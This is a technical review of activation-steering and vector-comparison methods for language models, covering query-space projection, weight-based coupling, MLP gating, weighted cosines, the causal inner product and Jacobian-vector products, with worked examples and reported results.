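Attention scores matter much more in query-space steering, which adds a vector to a head's queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) argues that this kind of steering damages a model's other abilities by drawing attention away from tokens it needs. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking claimed that a word problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

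Suppose the steering adds $\lambda r$ to a query. The score of token $a$ then changes relative to that of token $b$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,r^\top(k_a-k_b),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys. Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. They call this the focus set and the remaining tokens the tail. They then compute

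$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big]$$

over pairs with $a$ in the focus set and $b$ in the tail. If the columns of $U$ are the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, enough of them to account for 90% of the sum of its eigenvalues, key-orthogonal projection replaces $r$ with

$$\tilde r = (I-UU^\top)\,r .$$

This split uses a cut-off. The rows of the read matrix are the key differences, and steering uses only the unread part.

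For example, suppose the two focus tokens have keys $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and the only tail token has key $(0,0)$. Then $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the first coordinate accounts for 90% of the total and the projection removes it. Up to the constant factor, the steering vector $(-1,1)$ lowers the focus tokens' scores by 2 and 4 and leaves the tail's unchanged, which diverts attention to the tail. The projected vector $(0,1)$ raises one focus token's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, so it redistributes attention mostly within the focus set. Luo and colleagues suspect that this redistribution keeps the steering effective, but they have not separated it from other causes.

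The method applies the projection only to the 20% of heads where $r^\top\Sigma r/\lVert r\rVert^2$ is largest, and leaves the steering vectors in the other heads unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query-space steering reduced the average score on four tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and arithmetic from 59.6 to 26.6, while steering with the projection reduced it only to 55.5. The projection weakened the steering only slightly. The power-seeking score fell from 2.55 to 2.51 on a four-point scale, and the truthfulness score fell from 66.1 to 65.9.

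Even with the projection, arithmetic accuracy was about 9 points below the unsteered model's. Some methods steer more strongly, though they damage other abilities more. One that steers the input to the whole attention block reached a truthfulness score of 81.6 but averaged only 16.9 on the four tests. The projection also needs sample text to estimate $\Sigma$, though Luo and colleagues report that 250 examples are enough to recover much of the lost ability.

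The projection also clearly helped on long prompts. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of text and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved the fact 72.6% of the time with ordinary query-space steering and 88.2% with the projection, compared with 97.8% without steering. It followed the formatting instruction 36.4% of the time with ordinary steering and 71.6% with the projection. On prompts of 1,000 tokens, however, the projection slightly weakened the formatting.

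Luo and colleagues tried a stricter version of the method that would remove every direction along which a head's keys vary, so that steering would not change attention at all. It failed because removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variance in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Cheng and colleagues found that steering works almost as well without any change in attention scores, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it stops working. Cheng and colleagues steered in the residual stream, where a vector can still act through values, MLPs and the unembedding when the attention weights stay fixed. Luo and colleagues added their vector to queries, which affect the output only through attention scores, so keeping the scores fixed must remove its effect.

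The two studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues' 8.83% is a loss of control over refusal. It does not measure whether the attention changes they froze would have damaged arithmetic or retrieval. A residual-stream vector could divert attention in a way that adds almost nothing to its intended effect but still makes the model worse at other tasks. Luo and colleagues found that a standard residual-stream method severely damaged the four abilities they tested, but that damage could have come through values or MLPs, and they leave residual-stream steering to future work.

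The findings are compatible, and the missing experiment is fairly simple. One could steer the residual stream, freeze the attention scores as Cheng and colleagues did, and measure performance on unrelated tasks. If performance recovered, attention would be a cause of the side effects in residual-stream steering too. Getting the same result by editing the vector itself would be harder. In Llama 3.2 3B, the query maps of a single layer together have as many rows as the stream has dimensions, so removing everything they can read would normally leave nothing of the vector.

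The choice of behaviour may also matter. Refusal might depend less on attention than power-seeking or truthfulness does, and neither team tested the other's behaviours.

### Predicting coupling from the weights

Tracing a vector by intervention requires running the model many times. It takes less compute to compare what one component writes with what a later one reads, using only the weights. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested how well such a comparison predicts one component's influence on another.

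Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carry more than half of the verdict. They took pairs of statements that differ in a single fact and set the core's activation to values between the one it has on a statement and the one it has on its partner. At each setting, they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron or a single channel of an attention head, contributed to the verdict. They fitted the line

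$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 1 at the core's normal value to −1 at its value on the partner. The slope $\gamma$ is the measured coupling. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that the unit works against the core.

The wiring statistic predicts the size of this slope. If $w$ is the vector that the core writes and $\rho$ is a row with which the later unit reads the stream, the statistic starts from

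$$\frac{\lvert \rho^\top w\rvert}{\lVert \rho\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert} .$$

This is the absolute value of the cosine, and its square is the read share of $w$ for a reader with the single row $\rho$. A gated neuron has two such rows, and the statistic uses the larger value. Ahmad and colleagues express the result in standard deviations above the average for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and $\lvert\gamma\rvert$ was 0.55 in Llama-3-8B, 0.73 in Mistral-7B and 0.82 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 16 to 23 later units per model.

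Ahmad and colleagues state several limits. The statistic has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a unit supports or opposes the core. It ranks couplings but doesn't predict their size. It covers only the direct path from the core's output to the later unit's input and misses influence that passes through attention patterns. It also correlates just as well with the unit's overall effect on the verdict in the undisturbed model, so it may not measure coupling specifically.

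Alignment also matters only if there is a causal path from one component to the other. One neuron in Qwen scored 14 standard deviations above average, but it is in the same layer as the first core neuron and in an earlier layer than the second, so it can't read the output of either.

Ahmad and colleagues included only units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth or falsity, which further limits the result. One could search for a steering vector's likely readers by using it in place of $w$, but the correlations come from vectors that the model's own neurons write, and a steering vector may behave differently.

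Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name, and found that the relevant readers were query maps. Across ten later heads, coupling to two earlier heads had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a composition score for the queries. The correlations for keys and values were about −0.25. Their explanation is that the earlier heads supply information about where the later ones should attend. The sample is only ten heads, but the result is a reason not to extend Cheng and colleagues' finding about queries from refusal to every behaviour.

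### Why an MLP has no fixed read subspace

MLPs receive about half of the strongest edges in Cheng and colleagues' circuits, but the exact split gives no information about those MLPs. An MLP's input map normally has full rank, so the split leaves every concept vector unchanged and the projected cosine between two vectors equals their raw cosine. Cheng and colleagues also say they did not closely examine the role of MLPs.

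The full row space contains every direction that some neuron could respond to, but a particular activation may leave many neurons almost unresponsive. In an ungated MLP, a neuron computes $\phi(\rho^\top x + b)$, where $x$ is the normalised activation, $\rho$ is the neuron's row in the input map and $b$ is a bias. If $\phi$ is zero for negative inputs, small changes to $x$ don't affect the neuron's output while $\rho^\top x$ is below $-b$. Once $\rho^\top x$ exceeds $-b$, the neuron responds to changes along $\rho$. The activation therefore determines whether the neuron responds, but doesn't change the direction it reads.

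In a gated MLP, the direction changes too. Each neuron has a gate row $g$ and a second row $p$, and computes

$$a(x) = \phi(g^\top x)\,(p^\top x).$$

Ahmad and colleagues list this form for all four of their main models, with $\phi$ a smooth function such as Swish. For a small change in $x$, the neuron's effective read row is the gradient

$$\nabla a(x) = \phi'(g^\top x)\,(p^\top x)\,g \;+\; \phi(g^\top x)\,p .$$

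Both coefficients depend on $x$. When the gate is closed, with $g^\top x$ far below zero, both are nearly zero and the neuron reads almost nothing. When the gate is open, the neuron reads a mixture of $g$ and $p$ whose proportions depend on the activation.

Take a neuron with $g=(1,0)$, $p=(0,1)$ and the Swish function $\phi(t)=t/(1+e^{-t})$.

| Activation $x$ | Effective read row |
|---|---|
| $(5,2)$ | $(2.05,\ 4.97)$ |
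| $(5,0)$ | $(0,\ 4.97)$ |
| $(-5,2)$ | $(-0.05,\ -0.03)$ |

A small push along the first coordinate changes the neuron's output at $(5,2)$ but has no effect at $(5,0)$. A push along the second coordinate has a strong effect at both activations and almost none at $(-5,2)$. So no fixed choice of read and unread directions describes all three cases.

Strong steering can also open a closed gate. Adding $(10,0)$ to the activation $(-5,2)$ raises the neuron's output from −0.07 to 9.93, whereas the prediction from the effective read row at $(-5,2)$ is a fall of about 0.5. A direction that looks unread for a small push can therefore have a large effect at the strength used in practice.

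One can still split a vector against an MLP one activation at a time, by computing every neuron's effective read row, stacking the rows into a matrix, and applying a cut-off to its singular values. Neurons with closed gates contribute rows close to zero and hardly affect the result. The read share will vary from token to token, so its spread is worth reporting along with its average. It also helps to multiply the matrix by the MLP's output map before applying the cut-off, because two neurons may respond to the same direction and then cancel when they write to the stream.

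Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that input dependence matters less for changes within the model's usual range. Most of their later units were MLP neurons, and straight lines fitted to the units' responses at three settings of the core predicted the responses at two further settings fairly well, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range of response. But these responses were averaged over hundreds of statements, and an average can follow a straight line even if the individual responses do not. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core beyond its value on the partner statement, the later units' responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

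## Comparing two vectors after the projection

After choosing a reader and a cut-off, a researcher can compare two concept vectors by comparing their projections onto the subspace that the reader reads. The cosine similarity of the original vectors also includes their components in directions that the reader does not read.

### Projected cosine and readout cosine

Let $P$ be the projection onto the read subspace. The projected cosine is the cosine of the two read parts, and the readout cosine is the cosine of the reader's two outputs:

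$$\cos_P(u,v)=\frac{(Pu)^\top(Pv)}{\lVert Pu\rVert\,\lVert Pv\rVert},\qquad \cos_W(u,v)=\frac{(Wu)^\top(Wv)}{\lVert Wu\rVert\,\lVert Wv\rVert}.$$

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the components of $u$ and $v$ along the $i$-th right singular vector, the numerator of the projected cosine is $\sum_{i\le r}a_ib_i$ and that of the readout cosine is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2a_ib_i$. The projected cosine weights every kept direction equally and depends on the cut-off $r$. The readout cosine needs no cut-off because it weights each direction by its squared singular value.

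The readout cosine also stays the same under any change of coordinates in the residual stream, because $Wu$ and $Wv$ do not change. The projected cosine, like the read share, is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations. But the readout cosine depends on the coordinates of the reader's output. For a value map these are arbitrary, because one can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and undo this in $W_O$. Using $W_OW_V$ instead of $W_V$ avoids the problem, because the output is then back in the residual stream.

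Both cosines ignore length. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat a steering vector and its multiples as equivalent, because changing the strength turns one into the other. Similarly, a readout cosine of 1 means that $u$ and $v$ push the reader in the same direction, and multiplying $v$ by $\lVert Wu\rVert/\lVert Wv\rVert$ makes the pushes equal.

### How raw cosine mixes the two parts

The read part of one vector is perpendicular to the unread part of the other, so with $Q = I-P$,

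$$u^\top v = (Pu)^\top(Pv) + (Qu)^\top(Qv).$$

If $s_u$ is the read share of $u$, its read part has length $\sqrt{s_u}\,\lVert u\rVert$ and its unread part has length $\sqrt{1-s_u}\,\lVert u\rVert$. Dividing both sides by $\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert$ gives

$$\cos(u,v)=\sqrt{s_us_v}\;\cos_P(u,v)+\sqrt{(1-s_u)(1-s_v)}\;\cos_Q(u,v),$$

where $\cos_Q$ is the cosine of the unread parts.

Suppose both vectors have a read share of 0.2, their projected cosine is 0.9, and their unread parts are perpendicular. The raw cosine is $0.2\times0.9=0.18$, so the vectors look almost unrelated, although the reader receives nearly the same direction from both. If the shares are instead 0.05, the projected cosine is −0.5, and the unread parts have a cosine of 0.95, the raw cosine is $0.05\times(-0.5)+0.95\times0.95=0.88$. The vectors then look nearly interchangeable, although the reader receives partly opposite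 directions from them.

| Example | Read shares | Projected cosine | Cosine of unread parts | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden agreement | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Hidden disagreement | 0.05 and 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ | 0.33 and 0.67 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $(1,0,10)$ and $(0,1,10)$ | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Unequal shares | 0.05 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

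The middle rows use the three-dimensional vectors from the start, with the reader that drops the third coordinate. In the last row, the vectors point in the same direction within each part, but the raw cosine is only 0.64 because the two weights in the identity add up to less than 1 unless the shares are equal.

The identity also shows that a high raw cosine can guarantee little about the projected cosine. If both shares equal $s$ and the raw cosine is $c$, the projected cosine is certain to be positive only when $c>1-s$. For a value map with 128 rows in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would have a share of about 3%. With that share, a raw cosine of 0.94 is compatible with any projected cosine from −1 to 1. The worst case, −1, occurs when the unread parts coincide exactly and the read parts are opposite. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing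 Coherence* reports high cosines between extraction methods, but these don't determine what any single head receives.

If two vectors had the same read direction and unrelated unread parts, their raw cosine would be $\sqrt{s_us_v}$, the geometric mean of their read shares. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had similar circuits but raw cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. A shared read direction could explain this on its own only if that mean were about 10% to 42%. Anyone with the vectors and weights could check this for a chosen later component.

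### Chance levels and other traps

Two random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt r$. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine is the other's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's $r$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/r$. The standard deviation is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.125 in the 64 dimensions that one head of GPT-2 small reads. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore 13 standard deviations from zero in the larger space and less than two in the smaller.

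The projected cosine is useless when the read subspace is very small. If the subspace comes from a single row, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, the cosine is always 1 or −1. In two dimensions, 29% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9. Searching over many heads also inflates the largest cosine found. Among 216 independent comparisons of random vectors in 64 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine would typically be about 0.36.

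Zero is the right baseline for testing whether two read parts are related at all. A claim that two vectors are more alike in the subspace a reader uses than their raw cosine $c$ suggests should instead be tested against projection onto a random $r$-dimensional subspace, which gives a cosine of roughly $c$ with a standard deviation of about $(1-c^2)/\sqrt r$. For a raw cosine of 0.5 and a 64-dimensional subspace, that is 0.5 ± 0.09, so a projected cosine of 0.6 is only about one standard deviation above the baseline and is not good evidence for the claim. The two worked cases would stand out in 64 dimensions, where a random subspace would give 0.18 ± 0.12 and 0.88 ± 0.03 instead of 0.9 and −0.5.

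Even these baselines are too lenient for vectors computed from activations, because activations vary mostly along a few directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 for activations in a stream of 8,192 dimensions. If it uses a common definition of effective dimension, the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, then mean differences between random groups of examples would have raw cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.1 or more, compared with 0.011 for random directions. To account for this, one can compute many of the random-split vectors recommended earlier as a baseline for read shares, project them onto the same subspace and record the spread of their cosines.

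A high projected cosine can also come from read parts too small to matter. For the reader that drops the third coordinate, $(0.01,0,1)$ and $(0.01,0,-1)$ have a projected cosine of 1, but each has a read share of 0.0001 and affects the reader only a hundredth as much as a fully read vector of the same length. If the vectors are estimated, a read part this small may be mostly sampling error. To check, one can compute the concept vector separately on two halves of the data and see whether the read parts agree.

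The readout cosine has the opposite weakness, since a few large singular values can dominate it. Suppose a reader has singular values 20 and 1, and two vectors have components $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ along its singular directions. Their projected cosine is $(1-25)/26=-0.92$, but their readout cosine is $(400-25)/425=0.88$. Both are correct, and the reader's outputs are similar because it amplifies the small shared component twenty times as much as the large opposing one. With LLaMA-2's unembedding, though, the strongest direction mostly reflects token frequency, so two unrelated vectors that both raise the logits of common tokens could have a high readout cosine. Recomputing the cosine without the top one or two directions reveals such cases.

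### What to report

The raw cosine, both read shares, the projected cosine and a random baseline belong together, along with the reader and the cut-off. The read parts' coordinates in the basis of singular vectors are enough to compute the projected cosine:

```
compare(u, v, W, V):             # V holds the r kept singular vectors
    a = transpose(V) · u
    b = transpose(V) · v
    raw       = cosine(u, v)
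    projected = cosine(a, b)
    readout   = cosine(W · u, W · v)
    share_u   = (a · a) / (u · u)
    share_v   = (b · b) / (v · v)
    return raw, projected, readout, share_u, share_v
```

Researchers usually report only the raw cosine, sometimes even for vectors from different layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors made with different prompt cues in Gemma-3 12B, each taken at the layer selected for it. Three of them have pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they come from layers between 12 and 41. The paper justifies the comparison by noting that the residual stream is additive, so all layers share one space. That makes the cosine well defined, but many components that can read a vector added at layer 12 come too early to read one added at layer 41. A projected cosine between the two would make sense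 only for a component that comes after both layers.

No published study appears to report both raw and projected cosines for the same set of concept vectors, so it is unknown how often raw cosine misleads in practice. The closest comparisons weight directions by something other than what a chosen later component reads, and they fit the same formula.

### One formula for all the cosines

Each of these measures is a case of

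$$\cos_M(u,v)=\frac{u^\top Mv}{\sqrt{u^\top Mu}\,\sqrt{v^\top Mv}},$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that sets how much each direction counts. In the table, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding's rows, with every token counted equally.

| Vectors | $M$ | What the cosine compares |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $I$ | Whole vectors (raw cosine) |
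| Steering vectors | $P$ | Read parts (projected cosine) |
| Steering vectors | $W^\top W$ | The reader's outputs (readout cosine) |
| Probe vectors | $\Sigma$ | The probes' scores |
| Differences between token rows | $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ | Concepts under the causal inner product |

Steering vectors and probes need different matrices because they transform differently under a change of coordinates $h'=Ah$. The weighted cosine of two steering vectors stays the same only if $M$ becomes $A^{-\top}MA^{-1}$, as $W^\top W$ does. For probes, $M$ must become $AMA^\top$, as a covariance of activations does. With the wrong kind of matrix, the cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

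### Comparing probes by their scores

For two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$ is the covariance of their scores, so $\cos_\Sigma$ is the correlation between the scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The probes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a raw cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of $99/101\approx 0.98$. The probes rank examples almost identically because they differ only in the second coordinate, along which the activations hardly vary.

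Ying and colleagues tested this measure on probes for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe on one kind of true and false statement, such as logical or fictional claims, or on one kind of lie, and tested it on the others. They then computed the cosine between that probe and one trained on the test domain, weighted by the test data's covariance. This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred (measured by AUROC), while the raw cosine explained 56%.

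*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to 24 datasets and two smaller models. Each cosine explained the following share of variance.

| Setting | Weighted cosine | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 70B, gender classification | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
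| Llama 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Algebra partly explains the near-perfect fit. The best linear probe for the test domain is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means in that domain. Substituting this probe for $w_B$ turns $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$ into a multiple of $w_A^\top\delta$, the gap between the two classes' average scores under the first probe. Dividing by the spread of those scores measures how well $w_A$ separates the classes, as AUROC does.

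Ying and colleagues derive the relation between AUROC and the weighted cosine for balanced classes with normally distributed scores. If $s$ is the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weighted cosine approaches $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ when the best probe separates the classes very well. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line. At $s=1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at $s=2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92.

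The measure needs labelled data from the test domain, and with such data one could measure directly how well the probe transfers. It also needs a real probe as its reference. When Ying and colleagues used the mean difference instead, the variance explained fell from 98% to 79%. This may be because a mean difference is a displacement, and under the rule about types $\Sigma$ is the wrong weight for a displacement. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance lowered the variance explained from 98% to 83%.

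High agreement between two probes' scores doesn't show that they would steer the model similarly, because $\Sigma$ contains no information about later components. In their study of truthfulness, Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific directions steered the model towards correct answers, but steering with a direction that classified well across domains slightly reduced performance. To compare probes as steering vectors, one should weight them by $W^\top W$.

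The rows of a read matrix are probes, so the activation covariance can also help compare two readers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads this way. It rotates each head's combined value-and-output matrix into the principal axes of the activations, scales each axis by how much the activations vary along it, and takes the cosine between the resulting matrices. The projection kernel, by contrast, gives full weight to shared directions along which the activations barely vary.

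### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues designed the causal inner product for a different purpose. Training doesn't determine how to measure angles between concepts, so they required concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Language and gender can vary independently because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian cannot, because a word can't undergo both.

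Park and colleagues represent a concept by averaging differences between unembedding rows, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". To find $M$, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one freely varying concept doesn't help predict the value of another. Knowing that a word is French, for example, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves $d$ numbers undetermined. They say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and make the simplest choice, which gives $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$.

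Multiplying a difference between token rows by the same matrix, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, gives a steering vector. For the change from male to female, this vector is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average difference. Adding it to the activation just before the unembedding in LLaMA-2 7B made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely continuation of "Long live the".

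Park and colleagues also compared causal and raw cosines on the same 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2, the raw cosine was already near zero for most pairs of concepts that can vary independently, but it was high between the change from common to rare words and many unrelated concepts. The causal cosine was lower for those pairs. It was also higher than the raw cosine between English-to-French and two other contrasts involving French, where the raw cosine was low. In Gemma-2B, the raw cosine failed to reflect meaning, while the causal cosine still seemed to work.

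*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the main objection, which is that this method produces nearly perpendicular concepts by default. Multiplying by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, called whitening, gives the token rows the same variance in every direction. If the stream had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all tokens exactly perpendicular, and any invented grouping of them would then show the predicted geometry. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the stream has dimensions, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

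The critique's experiments support this for a follow-up method by Park's group that applies the same whitening to hierarchies of concepts. Categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same near-perpendicular pattern as categories of animals. A random, untrained unembedding also gave this pattern. Words for joy came out perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. A near-zero causal cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

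Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *When Language Representations Interact* and study the exceptions. They computed causal cosines between 28 contrasts among eight European languages in three models. Most pairs of contrasts that shared no language were nearly perpendicular, and the larger overlaps matched known relationships between the languages.

Some of those overlaps may still come from the method. Suppose whitening makes the rows for an English word, its French translation and its German translation equally long and exactly perpendicular. The English-to-French and French-to-German differences then have a cosine of −0.5 because both contain the French word. This would happen with random rows too. A shared word could also account for part of the similarity between the French contrasts in Park and colleagues' comparison. Overlaps between contrasts with no language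 in common are better evidence, especially if they exceed the overlaps between nonsense contrasts built from the same number of words.

For steering vectors, the causal inner product uses $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, not its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) writes this covariance as $C^\top C/n$, where $C$ is the matrix of $n$ token rows with their average subtracted. The cosine of two steering vectors under the causal inner product is therefore their readout cosine for the centred unembedding. Using the inverse by mistake gives the most weight to the directions that the unembedding reads least. With singular values 1 and 0.01, for example, the steering vectors $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ have a readout cosine of almost 1, but the inverse weighting gives −0.98.

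$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ counts every token equally, whereas a model usually considers only a few tokens likely. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the matrix that accounts for this,

$$H=W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W,$$

where $p$ holds the model's next-token probabilities. This is the Fisher information, which measures how much a small push changes those probabilities. If all tokens are equally likely, $H$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) justifies the choice with a theorem by Chentsov. Up to scale, the Fisher measure is the only one on probability distributions that stays the same when one splits outcomes at random into finer ones.

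The cosine depends on the prompt because $H$ does. If two tokens share nearly all the probability, $H$ measures almost only the difference between their logits, so almost every pair of steering vectors has a cosine near 1 or −1, as with a one-row matrix. An average over many prompts is therefore more informative. $H$ also applies only to the final layer. For a vector added earlier, *FishBack* (2026) replaces $H$ with $J^\top HJ$, where the Jacobian $J$ maps a small change at that layer to the resulting change at the last layer.

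### When two autoencoder latents have the same effect

Sparse autoencoder latents are active only on some tokens, so comparing their effects requires comparing their activations as well as their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents from two autoencoders trained at the same place in a model. Latent $j$ adds $h_j(x)\,d_j$ to the reconstruction on input $x$, where $h_j(x)\geq 0$ is its activation and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. Removing this contribution changes the model's output by approximately $-h_j(x)Jd_j$. The causal similarity of two latents is the average dot product of their output changes, scaled so that a latent compared with itself scores 1.

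If the Jacobian is the same for every input, the activations separate from the directions, because

$$\mathbb E\big[(h_jJd_j)^\top(h_kJd_k)\big]=\mathbb E[h_jh_k]\;(Jd_j)^\top(Jd_k).$$

After scaling, the causal similarity is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}\times\cos_M(d_j,d_k),\qquad M=J^\top J.$$

The first factor is the co-activation, which runs from 0 for latents that are never active together to 1 for latents whose activations are always proportional. If two latents are each active on 10% of tokens, always at the same strength, and both are active on 5% of tokens, their co-activation is 0.5. With a weighted cosine of 0.8, their causal similarity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

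Suvorikova and colleagues point out that two perpendicular decoder vectors can satisfy $Jd_j=Jd_k$. The raw cosine is then 0, but the causal similarity equals the co-activation, which can be as high as 1. This is like the earlier example of $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, except that the reader is now the rest of the model. Conversely, two latents with identical decoder vectors have a causal similarity of 0 if they are never active on the same input.

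Two steering vectors added at constant strength to every token have a co-activation of 1, so comparing them requires only the weighted cosine. Co-activation matters for methods that steer conditionally. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* includes two that use a probe's decision boundary to determine when to intervene. Two such methods could add the same vector but have different effects because they act on different tokens.

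In a real transformer, the Jacobian changes with the input, so the product formula no longer holds. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, that a co-activation weighted by the size of each latent's effect limits how large the first-order similarity can be. Their experiments mainly compare latents by co-activation, so they don't show how often latents with dissimilar decoder vectors have the same effect on a model's output.

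## Counting indirect readers with the Jacobian

The splits so far use the weights of a single component, so they cover only what that component reads directly. A component can also respond to a vector indirectly, when a layer in between reads the part it ignores and writes the result into directions it does read. Take the earlier reader that passes on the first two coordinates and drops the third, and put a layer in front of it that adds half of the third coordinate to the first. The reader then receives $W(I+B)v$ instead of $Wv$, with

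$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.5\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(0,0,1)$, which used to have no effect, now changes the reader's output by $(0.5,0)$. The steering vectors $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ used to produce identical outputs but now produce $(2,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The null space now consists of the multiples of $(1,0,-2)$, because the indirect path cancels the direct one there.

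### Summing the paths

Real blocks are nonlinear, but each acts almost like a matrix on a small enough change. If block $k$ adds $f_k(h)$ to the stream, a small change $\delta$ in the stream becomes $(I+F_k)\delta$ after the block, where $F_k$ holds the derivatives of $f_k$ at the current activation. (Attention moves information between tokens, so $\delta$ has to include the changes at every position.) After $K$ blocks, the change is $J\delta$, where

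$$J=(I+F_K)\cdots(I+F_1)=I+\sum_kF_k+\sum_{j>k}F_jF_k+\cdots$$

This is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final activation, and each term on the right is one path. The identity matrix is the path that bypasses every block, $F_k$ is the path through block $k$ alone, and $F_jF_k$ is the path through $k$ and then $j$. A vector added halfway through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B passes 16 attention blocks and 16 MLPs, so there are $2^{32}$ paths, more than four billion. Multiplying the 32 factors sums the contributions of all these paths. Multiplying the result by the derivative of the final normalisation and then by the unembedding extends the Jacobian to the logits.

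The derivatives also include effects that a fixed read matrix leaves out. They contain the effective read rows at the current activation for an MLP, and changes in the attention weights for attention. However, $J$ depends on the prompt, the position where the vector enters and the position of the output.

### Computing Jv without the matrix

For LLaMA-2 7B, the Jacobian from one position to the logits at another has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million. The effect of a single concept vector requires only the product $Jv$, which is the rate at which the logits $o$ change as the steering strength $s$ rises from zero:

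$$Jv=\frac{d}{ds}\,o(h+sv)\Big|_{s=0}.$$

Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this in one run of the model. The program stores each intermediate value together with the rate at which it changes with $s$. At the steered layer, the rate is $v$ at the steered positions and zero elsewhere. A weight matrix multiplies the rate as it multiplies the value, and an activation function multiplies each coordinate of the rate by the function's slope at the corresponding value. The computation takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary run.

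```
jacobian_times(model, prompt, layer, positions, v):
    logits(s):
        run the model on prompt
        add s · v to the stream at layer and positions
        return the logits
    return jvp(logits, at=0, direction=1)
```

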